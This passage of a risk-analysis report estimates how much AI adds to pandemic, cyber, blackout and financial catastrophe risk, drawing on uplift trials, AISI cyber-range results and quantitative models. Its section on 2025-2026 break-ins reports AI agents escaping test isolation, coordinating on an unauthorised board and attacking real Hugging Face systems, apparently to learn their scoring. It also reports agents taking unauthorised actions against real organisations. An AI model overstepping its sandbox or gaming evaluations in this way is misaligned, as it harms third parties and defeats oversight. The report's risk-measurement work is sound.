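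This is almost the same as for epidemics, and it fits earlier work. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost per data breach, and *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites studies that put the exponent for cyber losses at 0.6 to 0.7. These researchers counted different things in different periods, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that cyber losses have a heavy tail.

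The similarity between the fitted curves for epidemics and cyber losses weakens one argument for ranking biology first at high thresholds. That argument is that epidemics become rarer more slowly with size than other disasters do. But the epidemic curves measure deaths, while the cyber curves measure victims, records or money. Cyberattacks have caused too few known deaths for anyone to fit a curve to them. The case for ranking epidemics above cyberattacks by death toll therefore has to rest on how each causes harm and at what point that harm stops.

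Henderson and colleagues extended their curve to estimate how often much larger attacks would happen. They expect an event 100 times the size of the 2023 MOVEit data theft, the largest in their data, about once every 206 years. They estimate that it would cause up to $200 billion in losses, which they conclude insurers could bear. There are three reasons to be cautious about the 206-year estimate.

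The number is the average waiting time across 10,000 versions of the data, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Averaging waiting times understates the yearly risk because long waits pull the average up. If half the versions gave a wait of 20 years and half gave 392, the average wait would be 206 years, but the average chance would be about 2.6% a year, or once in 38 years.

The curve also fits the historical list poorly. It predicts one event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years, but by Henderson and colleagues' own count, Johansmeyer's list has nine in 28 years. They reply that 82% of the losses came between 1998 and 2004, when the internet was younger and less well defended. That may be right, but those are also the years for which the list relies most on Mi2g. Either cyberspace has become much safer or the old estimates are too high, and the two explanations have opposite implications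 for how reassuring the recent calm is.

A lognormal curve fitted the claims slightly better than the power law, but the difference was too small to mean much. Henderson and colleagues kept the power law because they wanted a worst case. If the lognormal curve is correct, attacks on that scale are rarer than they estimate.

There is less evidence about how large blackouts and financial crises can become. Henderson and colleagues note that other researchers have found power laws in records of power outages. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* reports exponents of 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses, from causes such as fraud and failed systems. These are losses at single banks, so they don't show how often a whole financial system fails.

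### Even the present cost of cybercrime is uncertain

The cyber pathway includes ordinary cybercrime as well as large attacks. *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a 2026 GovAI report by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, estimates that ordinary cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the central estimate is right, one year of fraud, theft, ransomware and the spending to prevent them costs more than all cyber catastrophes since 1998 combined.

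The total consists of $200 billion that individuals lose, $200 billion that businesses and other organisations lose or spend on recovery, and $100 billion that organisations spend on defence. Much of the total depends on guesswork, as the business figure shows. In a British government survey, 43% of businesses had suffered a breach or attack in the past year, 16% of those had been harmed, and their worst incident had cost £8,260 on average. That averages about $726 per business across all businesses. Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied this by three to allow for other incidents, by 1.4 million businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from Britain to the world.

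They chose the factor of three by judgement. The global figure would be about $60 billion if only the worst incident cost anything, and about $1.2 trillion if all of the roughly 20 attacks a year on an average affected business were equally bad. They sensibly stay near the low end, because one bad incident probably accounts for most of a year's losses. But nobody has measured this factor, and the global figure varies twentyfold across its possible range.

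The figure for individuals has a similar weakness. It comes from a 2020 American survey that asked about six types of crime. Those six types made up 30% of complaints from individuals to the FBI in 2019 but only 14% in 2024, after investment and cryptocurrency fraud grew. Dividing by 30% gives a global loss of about $200 billion, while dividing by 14% gives about $440 billion.

Other methods of estimating losses from cybercrime are no more reliable. Lukosiute and colleagues compared 27 estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Scaling up the losses reported to the FBI gives $630 billion if victims report a tenth of crimes and $70 billion if they report nine-tenths. The highest of three models that RAND published in 2018 gives $22.5 trillion, more than a fifth of the world economy. It assumes that every company in an industry loses the same share of its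 revenue as companies whose attacks were bad enough to enter a database. Cybercrime Magazine's *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) repeats a prediction by the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures that damages would reach $10.5 trillion in 2025. That is 21 times the estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues, though it includes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, which they leave out.

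A 20% rise in cybercrime would add $100 billion a year, enough to reach the Delphi study's catastrophic level within twelve months, but it would be far too small to see in totals this uncertain. AI could therefore already have caused a catastrophe by that definition, and no one could tell from the totals whether it had.

### What stops each kind of disaster from growing

The main reason to expect epidemics to grow larger than other disasters is that infections spread on their own. Each patient can infect others, and travellers can carry the infection across borders before anyone notices.

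Not all biological threats are unbounded, and SARS is the best example. It spread to several continents in 2003 but killed between 774 and 916 people, according to the counts that Cirillo and Taleb cite. Health workers stopped it by finding and isolating patients, which was feasible because people with SARS were most infectious when they were visibly ill. Some biological agents, including the anthrax in the letters of 2001, hardly spread between people at all. To cause the largest disasters, a pathogen has to spread easily, escape early detection and kill many of those it infects.

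People also change their behaviour when they are frightened. Henderson and colleagues point out that many models of COVID-19 predicted too many infections because they didn't account for this. Marani and colleagues cite research suggesting that, in some countries, unchecked spread could have killed up to eight times as many people as died. These responses saved a great many lives, but the toll still reached 14.9 million, even with effective vaccines within a year.

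Malware can spread faster than a biological virus, but the owner of an infected computer can restore it by erasing it and reinstalling everything from a backup. Potential victims can also switch their machines off, as some companies did when they heard about NotPetya. Once the software's maker has fixed the flaw, the worm runs out of computers to infect.

Recovery isn't always so dependable. NotPetya destroyed almost every copy of the directory that Maersk needed to rebuild its network. According to Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had knocked that office offline before the attack. Without it, Maersk's recovery would have taken much longer. Restoring a hospital's computers also doesn't help a patient who needed an operation while they were down. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* recounts how the WannaCry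 ransomware led British hospitals to cancel surgery in 2017. The ability to recover therefore strongly limits losses of data and money, as long as backups survive, but it limits harm less where lives depend on a computer that is down.

A blackout can spread only through connected power lines, which limits the area it can affect. Blackouts are also usually short, because protective devices disconnect power stations and lines from an unstable grid before the equipment is damaged, and operators can then restart most of it within hours or days. In Spain and Portugal, most customers had power again by the next morning.

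Some grids serve far more people, though. In July 2012, a failure in India cut power to a region where more than 600 million people lived, about twelve times as many as in the 2003 blackout. Most of them had power again within a day. Hurricane Maria caused a smaller but much longer outage in Puerto Rico. It destroyed much of the island's grid in September 2017, and engineers took about eleven months to reconnect the last customers. A George Washington University study estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first six months from the storm and its aftermath, including the loss of power.

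No recorded blackout has affected as many people as India's and lasted as long as Puerto Rico's. GovAI's $100 billion scenario, in which 100 million people are without power for a week, is much smaller than that combination. It would be far larger than any recorded cyberattack on a grid, but only about ten times as large as the 2003 blackout, which started with overgrown trees and a software fault in an alarm system. Past accidents therefore make the scenario look much less far-fetched than past attacks do, though they don't show that an attacker could cause it.

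Unlike deaths, financial losses can shrink afterwards. A central bank can lend cash to a sound bank whose depositors all want their money at once. Exchanges can also halt trading automatically. During the flash crash, a five-second halt in futures trading helped stop the fall, and prices recovered because nothing had happened to the companies behind the shares.

The 2008 crisis shows the limits of this protection. Central banks lent enormous sums, but the crisis still cost trillions because many of the mortgages behind it were never going to be repaid, and lending can replace missing cash but not recover those losses. A central bank also can't create another country's currency. When Iceland's three largest banks collapsed within a few days of each other in October 2008, they had assets of about ten times the country's annual output, and its central bank didn't have the foreign money to save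 them. New money also wouldn't restore lost records of who owns what, which is why attacks on payment systems are a separate worry.

### How AI could make the past a poor guide

Even a complete record of past disasters would cover only a period when few people had the skill to cause one deliberately. AI could change how often disasters start, how large they become, or both.

Marani and colleagues calculate that if new diseases emerged three times as often, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur about every 127 years instead of every 400. They had animal diseases and environmental change in mind, but the arithmetic would be the same if some of the additional outbreaks came from laboratories or attackers. There is no evidence that AI will triple the number of outbreaks, but if it did, epidemics this intense would become much more common even if AI made no single epidemic worse.

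The size of the events could change as well. Someone with a design tool might select a pathogen for the harm it does to people, which natural evolution doesn't do. A capable attacker would target the parts of a grid that take longest to replace, which storms and equipment faults hit only by chance. If many companies relied on the same AI model, failures that used to happen separately could happen together, and a curve fitted to separate failures would underestimate the tail. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb similarly argued in *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Path* (January 2020) that growing travel links were making the tail of epidemics heavier.

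Changes in technology can also make disasters smaller. Fourteen of the 24 events on Johansmeyer's list happened between 1998 and 2004, although far more business has moved online since then. He takes this as a sign that defenders learned faster than attackers. AI that finds and repairs software flaws could continue that trend, and AI that speeds up vaccine development could shorten the next pandemic.

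The limits on a disaster's size that depend on people reacting in time seem the most vulnerable to AI. During NotPetya, some companies heard about the attack early enough to switch off their computers. Health workers had weeks to trace SARS patients, and central bankers in 2008 could often use a weekend to arrange a rescue before markets opened. An attack or market panic that AI systems ran from start to finish might leave people much less time to react, unless the defenders had automated their own response.

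## How much AI adds to each threat in experiments and incidents

Past disasters show how large each kind of event can become, but not how much AI adds. To measure that, researchers have to compare people who have AI with similar people who don't, which they have done for parts of biology. In cyber, they have mostly tested what an AI system can do by itself, and several real break-ins now add to the evidence. For blackouts and financial crises, there is very little evidence from either experiments or incidents.

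### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest experiment on biology is the Active Site trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its result surprised most forecasters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters companies use to catch dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the result.

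Participants worked alone, without a written method, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial isn't known to cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial had too few successes to settle whether AI helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence that these models didn't make novices as capable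 as virologists, but they may still have given some help.

People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though even this difference could be due to chance. Those with AI also succeeded at this about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

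Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks in a single statistical model. It estimates that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (under the model, the true value has a 95% chance of falling in this range). The estimated chance that AI helps at all is about 85%. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned one. Still, it uses far more of the data than the comparison of four people with five, and it suggests that AI probably provides a modest benefit.

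Real attackers could do better or worse than the trial's participants. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and an attacker could take much longer than eight weeks. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI abilities, says it isn't yet known whether such experiments overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. One of its staff helped to run the trial.

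### Why AI helps more with plans than with laboratory work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a much larger effect when it asked people to write plans. According to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

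When AI makes the odds of writing a feasible protocol 4.7 times as high, the increase in the share of people who can do it depends on how many could do it without AI. If 10% could, about 34% could with AI. If half could, the share would rise to about 82%. Both would be substantial improvements, but neither would mean 4.7 times as many people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a similar result for eight sets of computer-based biological tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it.

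These findings don't contradict the laboratory trial, because someone with a good protocol can still fail to carry it out. A novice with a perfect method for growing cells can still contaminate the dish by leaving the lid off. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera calculates that an attacker who must complete seven steps, with a 50% chance at each, has a less than 1% chance of completing them all (0.5⁷). Raising the chance at one step to 90% lifts the total only from about 0.8% to 1.4%.

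But the argument depends on AI helping with only one or two steps. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely at each of the seven steps, the overall chance of success would rise to about 9%, nearly twelve times as high as without AI. The trial covered only some of the steps an attacker would need, so it can't show which case is closer to the truth. There is no obvious reason to expect AI to help that much with steps such as finding a laboratory.

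Another reason for the gap is that novices get much less out of a model than it is capable of. Leading experts averaged 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test and novices with AI scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%, about twice as much as the novices. The novices may have asked the wrong questions or overruled good answers.

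Participants in the AI group also received bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for a task in which participants first had to work out at a computer which pieces of DNA to use. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 finished the task, so lack of practical skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

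But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 started the practical stage with materials and a method that could have worked. Of those, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% for all 56. If all 56 had started correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 23 would have finished. That is probably too optimistic, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the practical work, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how the others would have fared. Even so, a lack of correct advice accounts for a good part of what looked like poor practical skill.

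This matters because each new model gives better advice but doesn't improve its users' practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and they expect later trials to show more uplift. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed were more cautious. After learning the trial's result, they predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They hadn't seen the reanalysis, however, and forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast models improve at tests.

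Biologists also disagree about how much inexperience protects against misuse. Olvera stresses that much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing and can't easily write it down. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so governments shouldn't rely on inexperience as a safeguard. The trial partly supports both views. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow human cells, which the organisers had expected to be much harder, but hardly any participants completed the three core tasks.

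AISI says that in its own unpublished studies, novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. In the Active Site trial, however, heavier users did no better at growing cells. The results may differ because the tasks did, or because people whose experiments were going well had more to ask about. AISI also doesn't say how many novices succeed at its tasks without AI, so its results don't show how much the model helped.

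The newest trial has the same gap. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small study in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, without doing any laboratory work. Those using a pre-release version of the company's Beam model scored lower than those using Kimi K3, a rival. This comparison helps a company decide whether releasing its model would increase the existing risk, but every participant had an AI model, so the study can't show how much either model adds to an internet search.

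AI clearly helps novices with biological planning. It probably gave them modest help in the laboratory in mid-2025, and may well give more now. Some companies already act as if the help were large. Anthropic, for example, treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known biological weapons, according to MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the company's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a reasonable precaution, but it isn't a measurement of how much the models help novices in the laboratory.

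### Simulated attacks on undefended networks

To test cyber skills, AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and lets a model attack them with no human help. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

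In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step test, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published the following month, gives results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

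| Simulated network | Mythos Preview, April | Newer Mythos Preview, May | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company network) | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Not completed | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

The rise from three to six isn't strong evidence of improvement on its own. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much nearly one time in five by chance. The Cooling Tower result makes it more likely that the newer version is better, because no model had completed that range before.

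Cooling Tower is also the closest of these tests to the infrastructure pathway. The Decoder describes it as a simulation of an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a power station or a factory. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed on it, but AISI points out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The later success shows only that a model can complete an attack on one small simulated plant. A real power company also has protective devices, and engineers who can take over by hand.

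Neither range has active defenders, and models aren't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The networks are also small, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. In a real company, somebody might notice a strange login and disconnect the machine before the attack was finished. AISI therefore says that it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The tests do show that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, and many organisations have networks like these.

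The tests may also understate the threat in some ways. AISI capped the computing power each attempt could use, and performance was still rising at the cap. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the two models in the table exceeded that trend. AISI also found in 2026 that two leading open models, which anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, so attackers without access to the best models don't have to wait long for similar capabilities.

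A cyber range measures what a model can do alone, so these results don't show uplift, meaning how much the model adds for an attacker. A criminal gang with skilled hackers may gain mainly speed, while a teenager who couldn't previously have broken into anything may gain a great deal. No cyberattack experiment described here has a control group like the one at Active Site, so biology has the better experiment on uplift, though cyber has the more dramatic results. Estimating expected harm from either field's results requires a model of everything else an attacker has to do.

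### Break-ins in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The attackers got into only a small number of the targets. Claude also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or labelled public information as secret.

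Unlike a simulation, the campaign shows that a real attacker found AI worth using. But state-backed spies were breaking into such organisations long before language models existed. AI probably helped them mainly by letting a few people keep up attacks that would otherwise have needed a larger team. The 80–90% estimate describes how the work was divided, not how much more damage the group did.

No criminal started the break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's real systems. METR concluded that they seemed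 mainly to be trying to learn how the test would be scored.

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, and that a harmful software package made by one model had run on 15 systems. In a routine AISI cyber test, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to attempt such attacks in simulations. With OpenAI's cyber filters off, the model completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web.

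These events were small by any catastrophe threshold in use. The accounts describe intrusions but no deaths. Even if each of the espionage campaign's 30 targets had lost $10 million, a high estimate given that the attackers breached only a few, the total would be $300 million. That is below the $1 billion of property damage that California's SB 53 sets as its threshold, and 0.3% of the $100 billion that the LEAP forecasters and the Delphi study used.

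The Hugging Face attack deserves more attention than its damage alone would suggest. Thousands of companies download models and software from the site, so an attacker who quietly altered popular files could reach many of them at once. The agents also coordinated on a large scale without anyone asking them to. This is evidence of how a larger disaster might start, but it does not help estimate how much damage one would do.

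There is much less evidence for the other three pathways. None of the widely reported AI incidents of these two years was an epidemic, a blackout or a financial crisis. The closest evidence on biological risk comes from Las Vegas, where police said in January 2025 that a man who had blown up a vehicle outside a hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. So some people who intend violence do consult chatbots, and some have probably asked about pathogens. By July 2026, no state-backed, AI-enabled attack on infrastructure had met even the RAND Forecasting Initiative's low threshold.

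The best-known financial case is older and smaller. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on social media. The S&P 500 index of American shares dipped by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes. The incident shows that markets can react to false information before anyone checks it. The dip was far too small and brief to be a crisis, and investors lost very little unless they sold during it.

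### Why most of the evidence is about cyber

Part of the imbalance arises because biology trials are expensive and slow. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and METR says it took four people working full time for more than a year. AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. AISI, by contrast, could test two versions of the same model on the same network within weeks of each other. The evidence on biology will therefore keep falling behind unless someone pays for regular trials. METR wants one every six months, and MCNAIR has urged Anthropic to run more tests with human participants.

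Ethics limits biological research even more than money does. Researchers can run an entire attack on a cyber range because the company and its data are fictional. No responsible laboratory would let volunteers make and release a dangerous pathogen, so biological experiments have to use harmless substitutes and stop well before anyone could get hurt. Researchers also withhold some of what they learn. For example, AISI doesn't publish the details of its most dangerous biological tasks because they might help an attacker.

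Cyber tests aren't perfectly safe, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Their failures widen the imbalance, because an escape from a cyber test is itself a cyber incident. Many of the best-known incidents of 2026 came from AI developers and evaluators testing their own systems. When an AI model misbehaves in a conversation about biology, there is nothing for a journalist to report unless a person or an automated laboratory acts on what it says.

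Real incidents also provide more evidence about cyberattacks than about biological attacks. Criminals attack computers every day, and the companies they attack keep logs. AI companies can sometimes watch the misuse as it happens, which is how Anthropic was able to report the espionage campaign. Very few people try to cause an epidemic. A failed attempt might leave no trace, and doctors might mistake a successful one for a natural outbreak.

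A lack of biological incidents is weak evidence of safety. If the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths is 0.3%, as the median expert thought, there is a 99.4% chance of seeing none in two years. If the yearly chance is 1.5%, the chance of seeing none is still 97%. These results are so close that a government can't use two years without such an epidemic to decide which forecast to believe. Cyberattacks happen all the time, so a government can learn quite a lot about their frequency and cost from two years of records, provided that victims report them.

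There is more evidence of AI uplift for cyberattacks, but that doesn't show that the uplift is larger or that cyberattacks are the greater danger, because uplift doesn't measure how much harm an attack does. Suppose better tests showed that AI quadruples a hacker's chance of success but raises the chance of a human-caused epidemic by only 40%. Cyber would rank far higher by uplift. But if the annual chance of such an epidemic starts at the experts' figure of 0.3%, the 40% increase would add 120 expected deaths a year, even if each epidemic killed only 100,000 people. Whether the larger increase in hackers' success did more harm would depend on what they attacked, which a success rate on a simulated network doesn't measure.

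## Step-by-step risk models of biological attacks, worms and cybercrime

To estimate harm from a success rate in a laboratory or on a simulated network, researchers also need to know how many attackers there are, how often they try and how much damage they do. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built models that combine these numbers for nine kinds of cyberattack, for computer worms and for epidemics started by lone attackers. According to the models, a worm is much more likely than an epidemic to cause a disaster in a given year, but epidemics do more expected harm. This difference in expected harm depends heavily on the monetary value placed on a human life, and most of the estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

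### Four factors multiplied together

The method splits a scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm each success does. Researchers estimate every factor with and without AI, then multiply. Suppose, to invent an example, that 20 criminal gangs each attack 50 small companies a year:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
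|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 20 | 25 | 1.25 times |
| Attempts per gang per year | 50 | 80 | 1.6 times |
| Chance of success | 10% | 12% | 1.2 times |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1.25 million | 1.25 times |
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $300 million | 3 times |

AI triples the loss here, although no single factor rises by more than 60%. An experiment that measured only the chance of success would show a 20% increase and would not capture most of the added loss.

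Errors in the factors also multiply. Suppose the researchers are 90% sure that each factor's value without AI lies between half and twice their best guess. If all four guesses were twice the true value, the true loss would be about $6 million, and if all four were half the true value, it would be $1.6 billion. Usually some errors cancel out. If the errors are independent and follow a lognormal distribution, the 90% range for the total is $25 million to $400 million. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, for example because the researchers overestimate criminals in general, the range is wider.

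Estimates with AI are less certain because nobody has seen how future AI systems will perform. If each of those factors could be three times too high or too low, the range runs from about $33 million to $2.7 billion. High values pull the average, or expected loss, above the best guess, to about $140 million without AI and $730 million with it. The expected loss is therefore about five times as high with AI, although the best guess only triples. Greater uncertainty about AI would raise the expected loss even if the best guess stayed the same.

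Researchers usually find the range by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from the range the experts gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this method to nine scenarios. The scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to a leading state spying on another government. Two are ransomware attacks, one on a small company and one on a large company, and two involve sabotage of infrastructure such as a power or water plant.

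They split the chance of success further, using a standard catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers. An attack succeeds only if every tactic in the scenario does:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

Each term is the chance of completing a step for an attacker who has completed the one before.

To estimate what AI adds, Murray and colleagues linked each factor to one of two tests of hacking skill. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies paid people to find. Experts looked at a task and estimated each factor, assuming attackers had an AI that could solve that task and every easier one. Researchers can then enter a new AI's test score directly into the risk model.

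This takes a lot of work. For just one scenario, ransomware against a small company, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with reasons and ranges, in each of two rounds. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine agreed to take part, and they covered only that scenario. For the other scenarios, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

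In the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Those differences multiply, and the human experts sometimes expected an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The human answers also had problems. One expert estimated a third as many attackers with AI as without it, perhaps after overlooking the baseline.

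With the best AI systems of October 2025, expected yearly losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. They were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve even the hardest tasks in both tests. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios. Murray and colleagues gave each factor credit in proportion to the logarithm of its increase. In the invented example, this method would give attempts 43% of the credit, but in their models attempts were never the largest factor. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks would attract the police and require more equipment.

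The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large companies, where AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the reduction is an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges with AI than the baseline had, and a narrower range has a lower average. If the gangs in the invented example gained nothing from AI but the researchers became certain of every factor, the expected loss would still fall from about $140 million to $100 million.

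There are also reasons to doubt the increases. The largest increase with current AI, in phishing by amateurs, has the least support because neither test measures the ability to deceive people, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. They also chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so an increase in seven out of nine can't show how often AI helps with cyberattacks in general. They recommend against using the exact numbers to make decisions, and the results for "current" AI are now a year old.

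A small percentage increase in cybercrime can still do a lot of damage because the baseline is large. In March 2026, Lukosiute and colleagues updated their cybercrime report to describe how much AI would have to add to cause another $1 billion or $10 billion of damage. Their central estimate of cybercrime damage is $500 billion a year, so these would be increases of 0.2% and 2%.

Multiplying the whole $500 billion by an increase from one of the nine models would be wrong, though. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* separates crimes that require hacking from crimes such as fraud that merely use the internet, and a test of hacking skill is a poor guide to fraud.

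### How much AI could add to the damage from worms

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by John Halstead and Luca Righetti, covers a single scenario in much more depth, in which worms wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many computers, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. The paper counts only economic damage and leaves out physical sabotage, espionage and harm to health.

Halstead and Righetti believe that one ability holds most attackers back. They call it developing an "elite exploit", a piece of code that meets four conditions:

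- It infects a computer without the victim doing anything.
- It lets the attacker run programs there from a distance.
- It gives the attacker at least an administrator's powers.
- It works on software that runs on more than 10 million systems.

The events of 2017 support their view. That April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits of this kind that the US National Security Agency had developed, and both worms used them within two months. Individual hackers often released worms before 2005, when security was weaker, which suggests that plenty of people would release one if they could.

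For each of five groups, from hobbyists to the most capable states, the model multiplies the chance that the group is able to launch such a worm by the chance that someone in it would be willing to. If the result for group i is pᵢ and the damage from an attack is D, then

Expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₅)] × D

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one group attacks. The model counts only the first major attack in a year, because that attack might inspire imitators or lead companies to improve their security.

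The AI scenario assumes that a study at the end of 2025 finds the leading models enable 25% of individual professional hackers to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. It also assumes that the models have no safeguards and anyone can download them. Under these assumptions, AI adds roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first attack.

Halstead and Righetti also asked people for the overall risk directly. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered in July and August 2025, and two of the experts completed only a shorter version. These were the median answers for 2026:

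| Estimate | Experts, no further AI progress | Experts, AI scenario | Superforecasters, no further AI progress | Superforecasters, AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that costs at least $10 billion | About 12% | 41% | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a very expensive worm roughly tripled, and expected damage rose three- to fivefold. These multipliers are more reliable than the dollar amounts. Halstead and Righetti consider the $10 billion and $15 billion baselines implausible because such worms have cost only about $1 billion a year on average since 2009.

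The high baselines probably come in part from tiny chances of enormous losses. The median expert gave about a 0.1% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in the year. If the loss were $5 trillion, this alone would add almost $5 billion to the expected damage, several times the historical average. But Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worm could plausibly cause at most around $150 billion of damage. People find it hard to distinguish one chance in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand, and with losses this large, that difference changes the expected damage by billions of dollars a year.

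Another weak point is the number of hackers. Respondents' answers implied that there are 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals, so a quarter would be 2,500 to 25,000 people. If each of those had a one-in-10,000 chance of releasing a worm in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 22% for 2,500 people and 92% for 25,000. The model has no separate factor for the size of each group, but Halstead and Righetti say they would probably add one if they built it again.

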